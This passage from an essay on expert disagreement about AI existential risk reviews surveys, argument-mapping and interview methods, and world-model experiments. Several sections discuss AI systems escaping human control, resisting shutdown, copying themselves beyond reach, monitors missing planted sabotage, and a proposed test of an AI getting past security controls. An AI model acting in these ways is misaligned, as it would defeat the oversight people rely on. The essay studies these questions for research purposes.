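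Each team has criticised the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could foresee the future. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions, many of which he thought took the existential-risk perspective for granted. In reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites a response rate of 15%, against 4% for the London survey, though the London team reports 7.6%, which counts everyone who began the questionnaire. AI Impacts also paid people to answer and did not mention risk in the invitation. Respondents who had given the subject little thought gave the same 5% median as everyone else, which is good evidence that a few alarmed researchers did not create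 the result.

This doesn't show that the 5% figure means much. AI Impacts admits that answers change with the wording, and that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for extinction and how much is for disempowerment. It also cites an experiment in which people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that an effect that large would replicate, but even a much smaller one would matter when measuring whether two experts have moved closer.

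Severin Field emailed 1,090 people to learn why experts disagree about existential risk, and got 111 responses, about 10% (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Most respondents were academics who had published on machine learning. They rated nine statements that Field had drawn from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, and their ratings fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as a possibly uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The whole sample was quite evenly divided on some of these points, with 51% expecting self-preservation drives to emerge and 35% thinking people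 could always turn AI off. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so this statement, the broadest in the survey, was among the least useful for finding disagreement.

Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. For example, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on. People who knew the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers). The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field then had respondents read a short text, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and rate the statements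 again, but their views hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

### Who counts as an expert

The choice of experts can change the answer more than anything that happens in the research. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an event at Harvard where the organisers gave the audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, whereas the AI researchers in the survey had said 5%. The wording and date differed slightly, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who attend an event about extinction are already worried about it.

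Specialists disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk at 60 to 80%, while others called it low and the evidence for it very weak.

| Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
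|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues (Grace and colleagues) | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| Authors of AI papers, including social scientists (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Greatest single worry | 3% named existential risk |
| Mostly academics in machine learning (Field) | Are catastrophic risks overstated? | 43% agreed |
| Nordic researchers and experts (Omni) | Chance of extinction or similar loss of control by 2050 | Low to 80%, and some would not estimate |
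| Audience at a Harvard event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 40–60% |

None of these groups is obviously the right one. Publishing a paper at an AI conference shows that someone can advance some part of the field, but judging how governments would respond to a dangerous system or how hard it is to make a bioweapon takes different skills. Ng consulted biologists about bioweapons, and organisers could consult relevant experts on every step of an argument, such as security specialists on whether a system could break out of its containment and forecasters on how long something will take.

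To make a shared list, organisers need enough people from each side to learn how each side reasons, rather than a representative sample. Field's survey had at most ten safety researchers, and most came from the fellowship that funded the work, so organisers can learn little from it about why worried experts worry. Organisers should also keep the Nordic researchers who declined to give a figure on the grounds that too little is known. A median leaves them out, although they may be the most likely to change their minds when research produces results.

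### Analysing public arguments

Many experts have already explained themselves at length, and researchers can work from the transcripts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. They used three language models, two working independently and a third that compared their output with the source and decided the final version. The procedure had four steps:

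1. The models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. They broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises that the guest had left unstated.
3. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and asked whether one person could hold both. If so, the pair did not count as a disagreement.
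4. For each real disagreement they found the premises that clashed. A clash was a root if it would remain after the others had been settled.

The models also labelled each premise by type. The first version of the study, in December 2025, used four types, but the current version separates forecasts from present facts. "No complex software has ever run indefinitely without a bug" is a factual premise, and "superintelligence will emerge gradually" is a forecast. Causal premises describe how one thing causes another, such as an AI assistant protecting its owner by filtering out manipulative messages. Definitional premises concern the meanings of words, and evaluative premises concern values.

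On existential risk the models compared 9,182 pairs and judged that 82% of them really disagreed. The roots of those disagreements were distributed quite differently from the premises:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests spent much of their time on facts but mostly accepted each other's factual claims. Two-thirds of the roots of their disagreements were about what will happen or what would cause it, and about 4% were about definitions. Only 11% were clashes of values, which is fairly encouraging for Hinton and Ng. When the same method was used on discussions of AI companions, values accounted for about a third of the clashes, and only 26% of the pairs disagreed at all once the models had checked whether one person could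 hold both views.

The source has serious limits. Fridman chooses the guests, and they are talking to a general audience, so they may give the reasons that sound best rather than the ones that persuaded them. The recordings run from 2018 to 2026, so the models sometimes contrast a remark made before ChatGPT with one made years after it. About three-quarters of the conclusions rest on at least one premise that the models added to complete the argument. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but these came from the same 30 summaries on which the students had criticised an earlier version. They did not check the later step of finding the clashes. In 74% of cases on existential risk, the first two models both found the clash that the third one chose.

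A root disagreement is also different from a crux. The models were used to check whether settling one disagreement would resolve another, but not whether it would change the speaker's opinion of the risk, which only the speaker can say.

Argument maps are an older way to find disagreements in published writing. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main disputed hypotheses in AI alignment, with arrows showing which ones bear on which. The disputes included whether advanced AI will be a single goal-directed agent or a collection of separate services, and whether progress will come in a sudden jump. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) later expanded the diagram into a software model that can hold probabilities, so users can change one estimate and see how the rest change. The project published its summary report in 2022.

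A map shows how questions depend on one another, which a survey misses. If two people disagree about whether AI will be an agent at all, there is little point in their arguing about what such an agent would want. But the people who draw a map choose what to leave off it. Both of these maps draw mainly on the writings of people who study alignment, so someone who thinks the whole framing is wrong may not find their objection on either one. The bigger a map gets, the fewer people read it, and neither map shows organisers which boxes matter most to a particular pair of opponents.

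### Interviews

An interviewer can ask what would change a person's mind, a question left open by transcripts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that the Forecasting Research Institute built around this question between May 2022 and October 2023. The institute interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts.

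The interviewers first asked for a probability of extinction from AI by 2100. They defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause, which is much narrower than the AI Impacts wording. Then they asked for events that would shift the estimate substantially and that the person thought at least 10% likely. An event could depend on an earlier one, so each answer opened a branch with its own probabilities and further questions. The method is named after this branching.

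The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with written rules for what would count as a yes. One question covers the expert worry that AI systems would start to seek power. The answer is yes if, by 2050, an AI has done something like seize resources, manipulate people or spread copies of itself, and developers have then had to try to disable or destroy it at a cost of more than $5 million. The wording is clumsy, but people who disagree about AI risk could probably agree on whether this had happened.

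For each question, eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of extinction after a yes and after a no. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the question's value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to improve their forecast. A question about an event that would greatly change someone's forecast still scores low if they think the event will almost certainly never happen.

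For comparison, the superforecasters rated the ten AI questions that had attracted the most users on two public forecasting platforms, including a famous bet about whether a computer would pass the Turing test. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025, meaning a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 40 times if there were no real difference). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

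The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it should, because platform users pick questions that interest them and nobody designed those questions to be informative about extinction. It also relies on eight people's very quick judgements about tiny probabilities, which are hard to make. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that all their experts were worried about AI and all their superforecasters were relatively sceptical. Differences in which questions the two groups preferred could therefore come from their opinion of the risk or their skill at forecasting. The superforecasters mostly preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts also valued questions about whether researchers had managed to align advanced systems.

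The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet with an ineffectual response. A yes would change almost anyone's view, but it would come only after the deaths, and research can't answer the question sooner. Organisers making a research agenda would have to look further down the ranking for questions that researchers can work on now.

The process also took a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews, 75 carefully drafted questions, and a set of conditional forecasts for each question. The team now recommends turning only one or two events from each interview into questions, and suggests that language models could do some of the drafting. Organisers with a small budget could reasonably interview only five people from each side.

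### Conversations between opponents

Interviews produce each person's cruxes separately, and two opponents' lists may have nothing in common. Double crux is a method of looking for shared cruxes through conversation. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, developed it, and Duncan Sabien published a description in 2016. Two people state their disagreement as concretely as they can, and then each looks for their own cruxes. If they find a crux they share but disagree about, they discuss it instead of the original question.

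Suppose one person expects AI to escape human control and another does not. The first says they would change their mind if they saw AI systems reliably catch a more capable system misbehaving, and the second says they would change theirs if they saw the systems reliably fail. Whether AI systems can do this is then a double crux, and the two can design an experiment to test it. In probability terms, they are like Ada and Ben, who disagreed about the answer to a question but agreed on what it would imply.

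Double crux depends on good faith and on beliefs that rest on one or two main reasons. Some people hold a view for many small reasons, and losing any one of them changes little. Others name a crux that sounds respectable, then find that their view stays the same when the evidence goes against it. Most of the evidence that double crux works comes from people who teach or use it.

Opponents can also write down what they agree on. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. That month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will spread gradually, over decades, as electricity did. Readers treated the two as opposites. In November, authors from both sides published a joint statement, "Common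 Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology", in the magazine *Asterisk*.

They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem, that AI should not control critical systems, and that developers should be more open about their work. So much of the disagreement is about whether and when strong AGI will arrive, which is a much narrower question than whether AI is dangerous.

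Such a statement takes little work compared with months of joint research, and it resolves disagreements that were only apparent. But the people drafting it choose which propositions to include, and broad ones are easy to sign. For example, "alignment is unsolved" could mean an emergency to one signatory and an ordinary engineering problem to another.

### Working one disagreement down to questions

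The central disagreement among AI experts is probably whether advanced AI would escape human control. At the extremes, Field cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who thinks it is effectively zero. Both have been on Fridman's podcast, and Koçak and colleagues also use them as an example.

LeCun argues that the risks are overstated and manageable. He expects AI to improve gradually, so people can add safeguards as they go. He also expects many organisations to build it, so good systems can be used against any that go wrong, and he argues that new technologies have always produced countermeasures. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, and that an existential risk leaves no second chance. He expects AI systems to keep changing themselves, and compares keeping one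 safe forever to writing the most complex program in history and keeping it free of bugs for a century.

Before looking for research questions, it helps to check how much of this disagreement is only about words. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), suggests banning the contested term and asking both sides to state their disagreement without it. If they can't, the dispute was verbal. Here the term is "control". If we avoid that word, LeCun claims that people will catch and fix failures before any becomes irreversible, and Yampolskiy claims that nobody can prove an irreversible failure will never happen. One person could believe both, as many people do about nuclear power stations, so the two conclusions hardly conflict as stated.

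Yet a disagreement remains after the ban. Yampolskiy's 99% estimate shows that he expects a catastrophe, rather than merely seeing no guarantee against one. The remaining question is how likely a failure is to become irreversible before anyone fixes it.

The phrase "no second chance" needs the same treatment. The models found three root disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy, and in two of them this was Yampolskiy's clashing premise. LeCun could accept it, because an existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition. But he denies that the first serious failure would be existential. He expects smaller failures to come first and people to learn from them.

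Field's two clusters may also be talking partly about different systems. Some respondents who called AI a tool were describing today's language models, and one respondent complained that critics assume the warnings are only about those models. Asking each respondent which system they have in mind, and roughly when they expect it to exist, takes a minute and may resolve part of the disagreement.

The rest of the dispute about control suggests four candidate questions. The first three come from LeCun's and Yampolskiy's arguments, and the last comes from Field's survey.

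| Candidate question | If LeCun is right | If Yampolskiy is right |
|---|---|---|
| Do safeguards built for one generation of AI models still work on the next? | Yes, with repairs | Less and less |
| How far ahead must one AI system be before the others cannot stop it, and do leads get that large? | Further than any lead will be | Within reach of a self-improving system |
| Can people find and remove every copy of an AI that has spread to other computers? | Yes | No |
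| Do AI systems resist being shut down when nobody has trained or told them to? | No | His argument does not depend on it |

Researchers could start on all four now. For the first, they could try the same monitoring method on each new model and count how many planted acts of sabotage it misses. For the second, they could test stronger systems against weaker ones and measure how quickly competitors catch up with the leading developer. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a lasting advantage. The third needs an exercise on a sealed network, where one team releases a self-copying system and another hunts it down. Yampolskiy predicts that a system able to modify itself can always hide parts of its code elsewhere.

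The answers may not affect LeCun and Yampolskiy equally. Koçak and colleagues represent LeCun's case as three separate routes to the same conclusion, so he could give up one and keep his opinion. They represent Yampolskiy's as a single argument whose parts depend on each other, so one failed step would weaken it more.

The questions also need more precise wording. In the fourth question, "resist" could mean that a model argues against being switched off, copies its files first, or ignores the command because it is finishing a task. The written rule for answering yes would have to specify which of these count.

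## Making a contested question answerable: do AI models understand the world?

Hinton and Ng's example, whether AI models understand the world, is too vague to answer as it stands. But since 2022 researchers have been testing parts of the question, sometimes overturning each other's conclusions. The example shows how to turn a vague question into several precise ones. It also shows that some of the answers may have little to do with risk.

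### What the two sides argue

Hinton argues that predicting words from features and their interactions amounts to understanding. The features depend on context, so "bank" gets different ones in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan. AIM's account of the 2023 conversation also includes the argument that models seem to be building a world model. A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes, which a system uses to produce its outputs.

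In a June 2025 lecture, Hinton went further, arguing that language models can have subjective experience, as Kalvapalle (2025) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. Nick Frosst, a former protégé who co-founded the AI company Cohere, answered on stage that the models are "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree." Whether models have experiences is a separate question, which researchers don't need to settle to find out what models can do.

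The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known opposing argument in 2020. They argue that a model that learns only from text has access to the form of language, which is the words and their order, but not to its meaning. Meaning, in their account, links those words to something outside language, such as what the speaker wants to get across. They imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the messages.

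Today's models answer such requests easily, having learned from far more text than the octopus did. This weakens the story but doesn't refute the argument, which is about where meaning comes from. A more serious limitation is that Bender and Koller wrote about systems that learn from text alone, and developers now also train leading models on images.

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reviews both sides and explains why good test scores had not settled the matter. One example is a benchmark in which a model reads an argument and picks the statement that fits it. For an argument that people who commit felonies should be allowed to vote, the choices were "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony." An early language model called BERT scored almost as well as people. Other researchers then found that words such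 as "not" hinted at the right answer, and when they removed those clues, BERT did no better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that larger models may be using clues too subtle for anyone to notice.

They contrast this with human understanding, which they think relies on compact models of cause and effect. Their example is the progress from Ptolemy's complicated system of circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's law of gravity. But they suggest that AI may have produced new kinds of understanding unlike our own.

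In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked language researchers whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense." Of the 327 active researchers in the results, 51% of those who took a side agreed. The figure rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, so some who believed a model could understand must have doubted that such tests could measure it.

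The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked respondents to answer based on how they thought the field should use the word. The even split therefore reflects disagreement about what the word should mean as well as about the machines themselves. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. The two groups seem unlikely to have seen such different evidence, so they may have been using the word differently.

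### Dividing the question

The dispute contains at least four separate questions:

1. **Meaning:** what would count as understanding?
2. **World models:** do AI models hold internal representations of the world?
3. **Unfamiliar cases:** do they use those representations successfully in situations unlike their training?
4. **Danger:** would understanding, in any of these senses, make AI more dangerous?

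Organisers can divide a question like this by asking each side what it would expect to observe if it were right. Some replies will be choices about what words mean, some will be predictions that an experiment could check, and some will be causal claims. Separating these parts is useful when their answers can differ, as they can here. A system could have an accurate map of a city and still get lost, or it could navigate perfectly and pose no danger to anyone. The same procedure should work for other disputed terms in debates about AI risk, such as "agent" and "deceptive."

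People have to decide what "understand" means, because an experiment can't settle it. Either of the two definitions leaves little for research to discover, since Hinton's would seem to include almost any network that learns features and combines them, while Bender and Koller's excludes every model trained only on text.

Several authors have proposed definitions that make the question answerable. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding relative to a chosen set of questions and the answers and explanations that would be acceptable. A system might then understand tides well enough for a sailor but not for a physicist, and organisers could write down the questions in advance. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, instead distinguish tiers of understanding and match them to what researchers have found inside models.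 They also argue that models differ from people in using many different mechanisms at once, so a yes-or-no answer would hide most of what is interesting. For a shared list, agreeing on a definition before seeing the results matters more than which definition the two sides choose.

### How researchers look for a world model

The board game Othello is a convenient test case because its "world" is just a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing discs, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs. Trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board. When the model continued games it had not seen, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before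 training.

Memory can't explain this. The team trained another version without any games that began on one of the four possible opening squares, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. But the model might have been relying on rules of thumb rather than keeping track of the board. To find out, the team used a probe, which is a small separate program that tries to read information from a network's internal numbers. It works like this:

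1. Researchers run the model on many games and record the numbers at one of its layers after each move. In this model there are 512 of them, called activations.
2. They work out from the rules what the board really looks like at each point.
3. They train the probe to predict from the activations whether each square is empty, black or white.
4. They test the probe on positions that they left out of its training, and compare the result with a probe of an untrained network.

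The simplest kind is a linear probe. For each possible state of a square, it multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂*x*₅₁₂

The probe predicts the state with the highest score. This calculation is too simple to work out an Othello board by itself, so if the predictions are accurate, the activations must already contain the information in a fairly plain form. A more complicated probe might work out part of the board itself, which is why the comparison with an untrained network matters.

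The linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. A slightly more complicated probe was wrong about only 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

This showed that the trained model's activations contained the board, but not that the model used it. For that the team needed an intervention, in which researchers change the representation and see whether the output changes to match:

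1. They give the model an unfinished game and note which moves it predicts.
2. They stop the calculation partway and alter the activations until the probe reports one square differently, for example as black instead of white.
3. They let the model finish the calculation from the altered activations.
4. They compare its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

After the change, the model's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had not affected them. The intervention worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. A model that had only learned which moves tend to follow which would not be expected to respond correctly to an impossible board.

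The failure of the linear probes turned out to be a mistake in the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model doesn't record discs as black or white. It records them as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. With those labels, a linear probe was right about up to 99.6% of squares. The intervention also became much simpler:

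*x*′ = *x* + *αd*

Here *x* is the original list of activations, *d* is the direction that the probe associates with a label such as "mine", and *α* sets how far to move *x* along *d*. This simple addition left 0.10 errors per position. So when a probe fails, the model may still contain the information in a form nobody has thought to look for.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the model's representation of the board was only part of the explanation. Late in the game, the model often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board, which suggests that it also used shortcuts. Hinton's side could therefore cite the representation of the board, while the sceptics could cite the shortcuts in the same network.

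A successful probe can mislead too. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a high score doesn't show that a variable is central to how a network organises information. The variable may be readable and still account for very little of the network's activity.

Another danger is that the information was already in the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, note that simple counts of which words appear together already contain a rough picture of geography. Finding the positions of cities inside a language model is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Their definition of a world model requires that

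*g*(*f*(*x*)) = *φ*(*w*)

where *w* is the state of the world, *x* is the input it produces, *f* is the part of the network up to the layer under study, *g* is the probe, and *φ* picks out the facts of interest, such as the contents of the squares. Both *g* and *φ* have to be simple. To count as learned, the world model must also not be readable from *x* by an equally simple probe. High accuracy is neither required nor sufficient. A program could play perfect noughts and crosses by looking up every sequence of moves in a table, and few people would say that it had a model of the game.

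### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The Othello results don't show how a model performs when conditions change. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that the usual test, whether the next move is legal, is far too easy. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time because the columns are rarely full, yet it has no information about the board.

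The team trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One model learned from shortest routes, one from slightly varied shortest routes, and one from random wandering. The models did very well by the usual standards. Nearly all their turns were legal, the shortest-route model found the best route 97% of the time, and probes recovered the taxi's position with at least 91% accuracy.

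The researchers then used a stricter test. If two taxi routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, the same onward directions are legal, so a model with a coherent map should treat the two cases alike. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and the random-wandering model, the best of the three, scored 0.50. The researchers also drew the map implied by the best model's routes and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

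The same weakness appeared when the researchers forced detours. When they replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with other legal ones, only about two-thirds of its routes remained valid, and at 10% almost none did. The random-wandering model did much better. Its success rate was still about half when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns with the ones it had assigned the lowest probability.

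For two years this was a standard example of a model that performs well without a proper world model. In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, two of whom also proposed the tiered account of understanding, found a good map inside the random-wandering model (*World Modeling in Transformers*). They could read 99.6% of intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. To test the streets, they inserted the representation of one intersection, gave the model a move and checked which intersection became most active next. It was the correct one for 77% of streets and among the top five for 93%.

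They also tested whether the model uses its representation of the taxi's position. They changed that position to a corner next to the destination, and for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn led to the destination at least once. Requiring only one success is lenient, but a model without a usable map should rarely achieve even one.

In their account, the model failed because it lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for a wrong intersection can override it. This happened mostly on long rides when the taxi still had far to go, which made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of one of the tests. Strengthening the signal for the true position, or removing the interference, made illegal turns much less likely. The stricter test seems to have measured this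 problem too. In all 146 pairs of routes the team examined, including the 94 that failed, the model had correctly placed both taxis at the same corner.

I find this reply convincing for the random-wandering model, but it doesn't cover the shortest-route models, which did far worse on detours and may well have poorer maps. An accurate internal map also doesn't make a model reliable at navigation. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a different training objective gave a more consistent map on the same kind of data, so training can help.

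### Planets and forces

A second dispute concerns the step from Kepler to Newton, which Mitchell and Krakauer had used as a model of human understanding. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will go. Newton's law of gravity also explains why, and it applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*²

The force *F* depends on the two masses and on the distance *r* between them.

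Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a language-model-style network on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. The team then trained it briefly on a new task, predicting the force on each planet, to see how it would generalize from few examples. A model that had learned Newton's law should have learned this task quickly.

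The model did badly. The researchers used a program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers, and applied it to the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method that started from the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

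The team also tested three commercial models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and got mostly poor results. But the team didn't tell the models in the instructions that the numbers were forces, and all three models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together, and it never learned this very well. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

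They then varied how many past positions the network could see and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. The scores below are *R*², where 1 means the probe recovers a quantity perfectly.

| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) | Force (Newton) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

When the network was given a long history of positions, it seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued the curve. When it was given only two positions, it had too little data to fit one, and represented the force instead. Fitting an ellipse predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen the network that was further from Newton's theory.

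These probe results show that the force can be read from the network, but they don't show that the network would apply it to a new problem, which was the test Vafa and colleagues set. Still, both replies from 2026 weaken the general conclusion that networks of this kind can't acquire world models. Whether a network acquires one, and which one, depends heavily on its data and design. "Do AI models have world models?" is therefore a poor question for a shared list unless it names the model and the part of the world.

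### What the mathematics of 2026 settles

Apart from the small test of three commercial models, these experiments used networks trained for a single narrow task, because researchers need to know the true state of the "world" to check a probe. The clearest evidence on how the most capable systems handle unfamiliar problems comes from their results in mathematics. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long a certain logic problem takes to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the proof came in a form a computer could check. The same month OpenAI posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt.

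The refutation shows that AI can be competent on problems that nobody has solved before. It can't have been in the training data, since many published results had assumed that the hypothesis was true. A model also can't produce a valid proof by relying on a giveaway word like "not". The new proofs are hard to explain if these systems only repeat what people have written.

A correct proof doesn't settle whether to call this understanding. Bender and Koller could reply that mathematics is the one subject in which form may be enough, because a proof is valid or invalid whatever its symbols refer to. Nor does a correct proof show how the system found it. The system may represent mathematical objects much as the taxi model represents streets, or it may combine an enormous stock of known techniques and discard what fails. And success in mathematics, where a system can check its own work, doesn't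 guarantee success in dealing with people, who are much harder to predict.

### Should any of this change an estimate of risk?

One view is that understanding matters because dangerous plans require it. An AI that tried to escape human control would be doing something its training had not covered, against people trying to stop it. It would have to predict their actions and find another way when a plan failed. A system that relied on shortcuts would probably break down, as the shortest-route model did after a few detours. On this view, evidence that models can use world models in unfamiliar cases should raise the estimate. In Ng's three-step scenario, that ability would make the last two steps more likely, since the AI would be better at avoiding detection and gaining the means to do harm.

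The opposing view is that a system's danger depends on what it can do and what it is trying to do, whatever we call the process inside. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who is worried about AI, makes a similar point about consciousness in *Human Compatible* (2019), arguing that competence is what matters. A chess program will beat most people whether or not it understands chess. According to Kalvapalle, Hinton described two dangers in Toronto: misuse by bad actors and superintelligent systems that act independently of people. Misuse does not require the machine to understand anything, provided its output works.

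The taxi model offers modest support for treating competence and goals separately. Beckmann and colleagues found that it had a separate "goal compass", which represented the direction of the destination. When they removed the compass, the model still made legal turns but could rarely reach distant destinations. Its knowledge of the streets and its pursuit of a destination therefore relied on at least partly different mechanisms. If larger systems are similar, finding a world model in one would not show whether it had goals, or whether any goals it had were harmful.

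Understanding could reduce some risks. A system that grasps what people mean by an instruction is less likely to do damage by taking it too literally, though it is also better able to deceive them. So people who agree that a model understands may still disagree about whether that makes it safer or more dangerous.

Both views count competence in unfamiliar situations as dangerous, and that competence is mostly what the first view means by "understanding". They differ over whether it helps to know the mechanism as well. Knowing the mechanism adds little if researchers can test a system in the situation they are worried about. But nobody can safely test whether an AI would succeed in taking over, so evidence about the mechanism may be useful in that case. The taxi model had a good map and a fault that small changes could largely correct, but it seemed to have no coherent map when judged by its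 routes alone. Someone who made the same mistake about a more powerful system could badly underestimate how close it was to being dangerous.

| Sub-question | Test | Present evidence | Bearing on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does "understand" mean? | None; both sides agree on a definition | An almost even split in 2022, with the word undefined | None |
| Do models hold world models? | Probes, followed by interventions | Yes for Othello and for one taxi model; varies with data and design | Small, except where nobody can test behaviour directly |
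| Do they use them in unfamiliar cases? | Detours, new tasks and unsolved problems | Mixed in small networks; strong in mathematics | Larger, since escaping control would be an unfamiliar task |
| Does understanding make AI more dangerous? | No single test; experiments can check whether better world models go with more persistent pursuit of goals | Very little; map and goal were partly separate in one taxi model | This is the link that experts dispute |

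I doubt any of these answers would change much for Hinton or Ng. They already agree that models understand to some extent, and Hinton worries about future systems that he expects to be more capable than people anyway. Questions about what AI can do have also scored low as cruxes in studies so far. The question about unfamiliar cases is the best candidate for a shared list, but it needs to be about a task that matters for risk. For example, researchers could let an AI system practise getting past one set of security controls, replace them with a kind it has never encountered, and measure how much its success rate drops. Before the test, Hinton and Ng would each have to say what result would change their estimate of the risk, and by how much.

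## Choosing the questions whose answers would narrow disagreement

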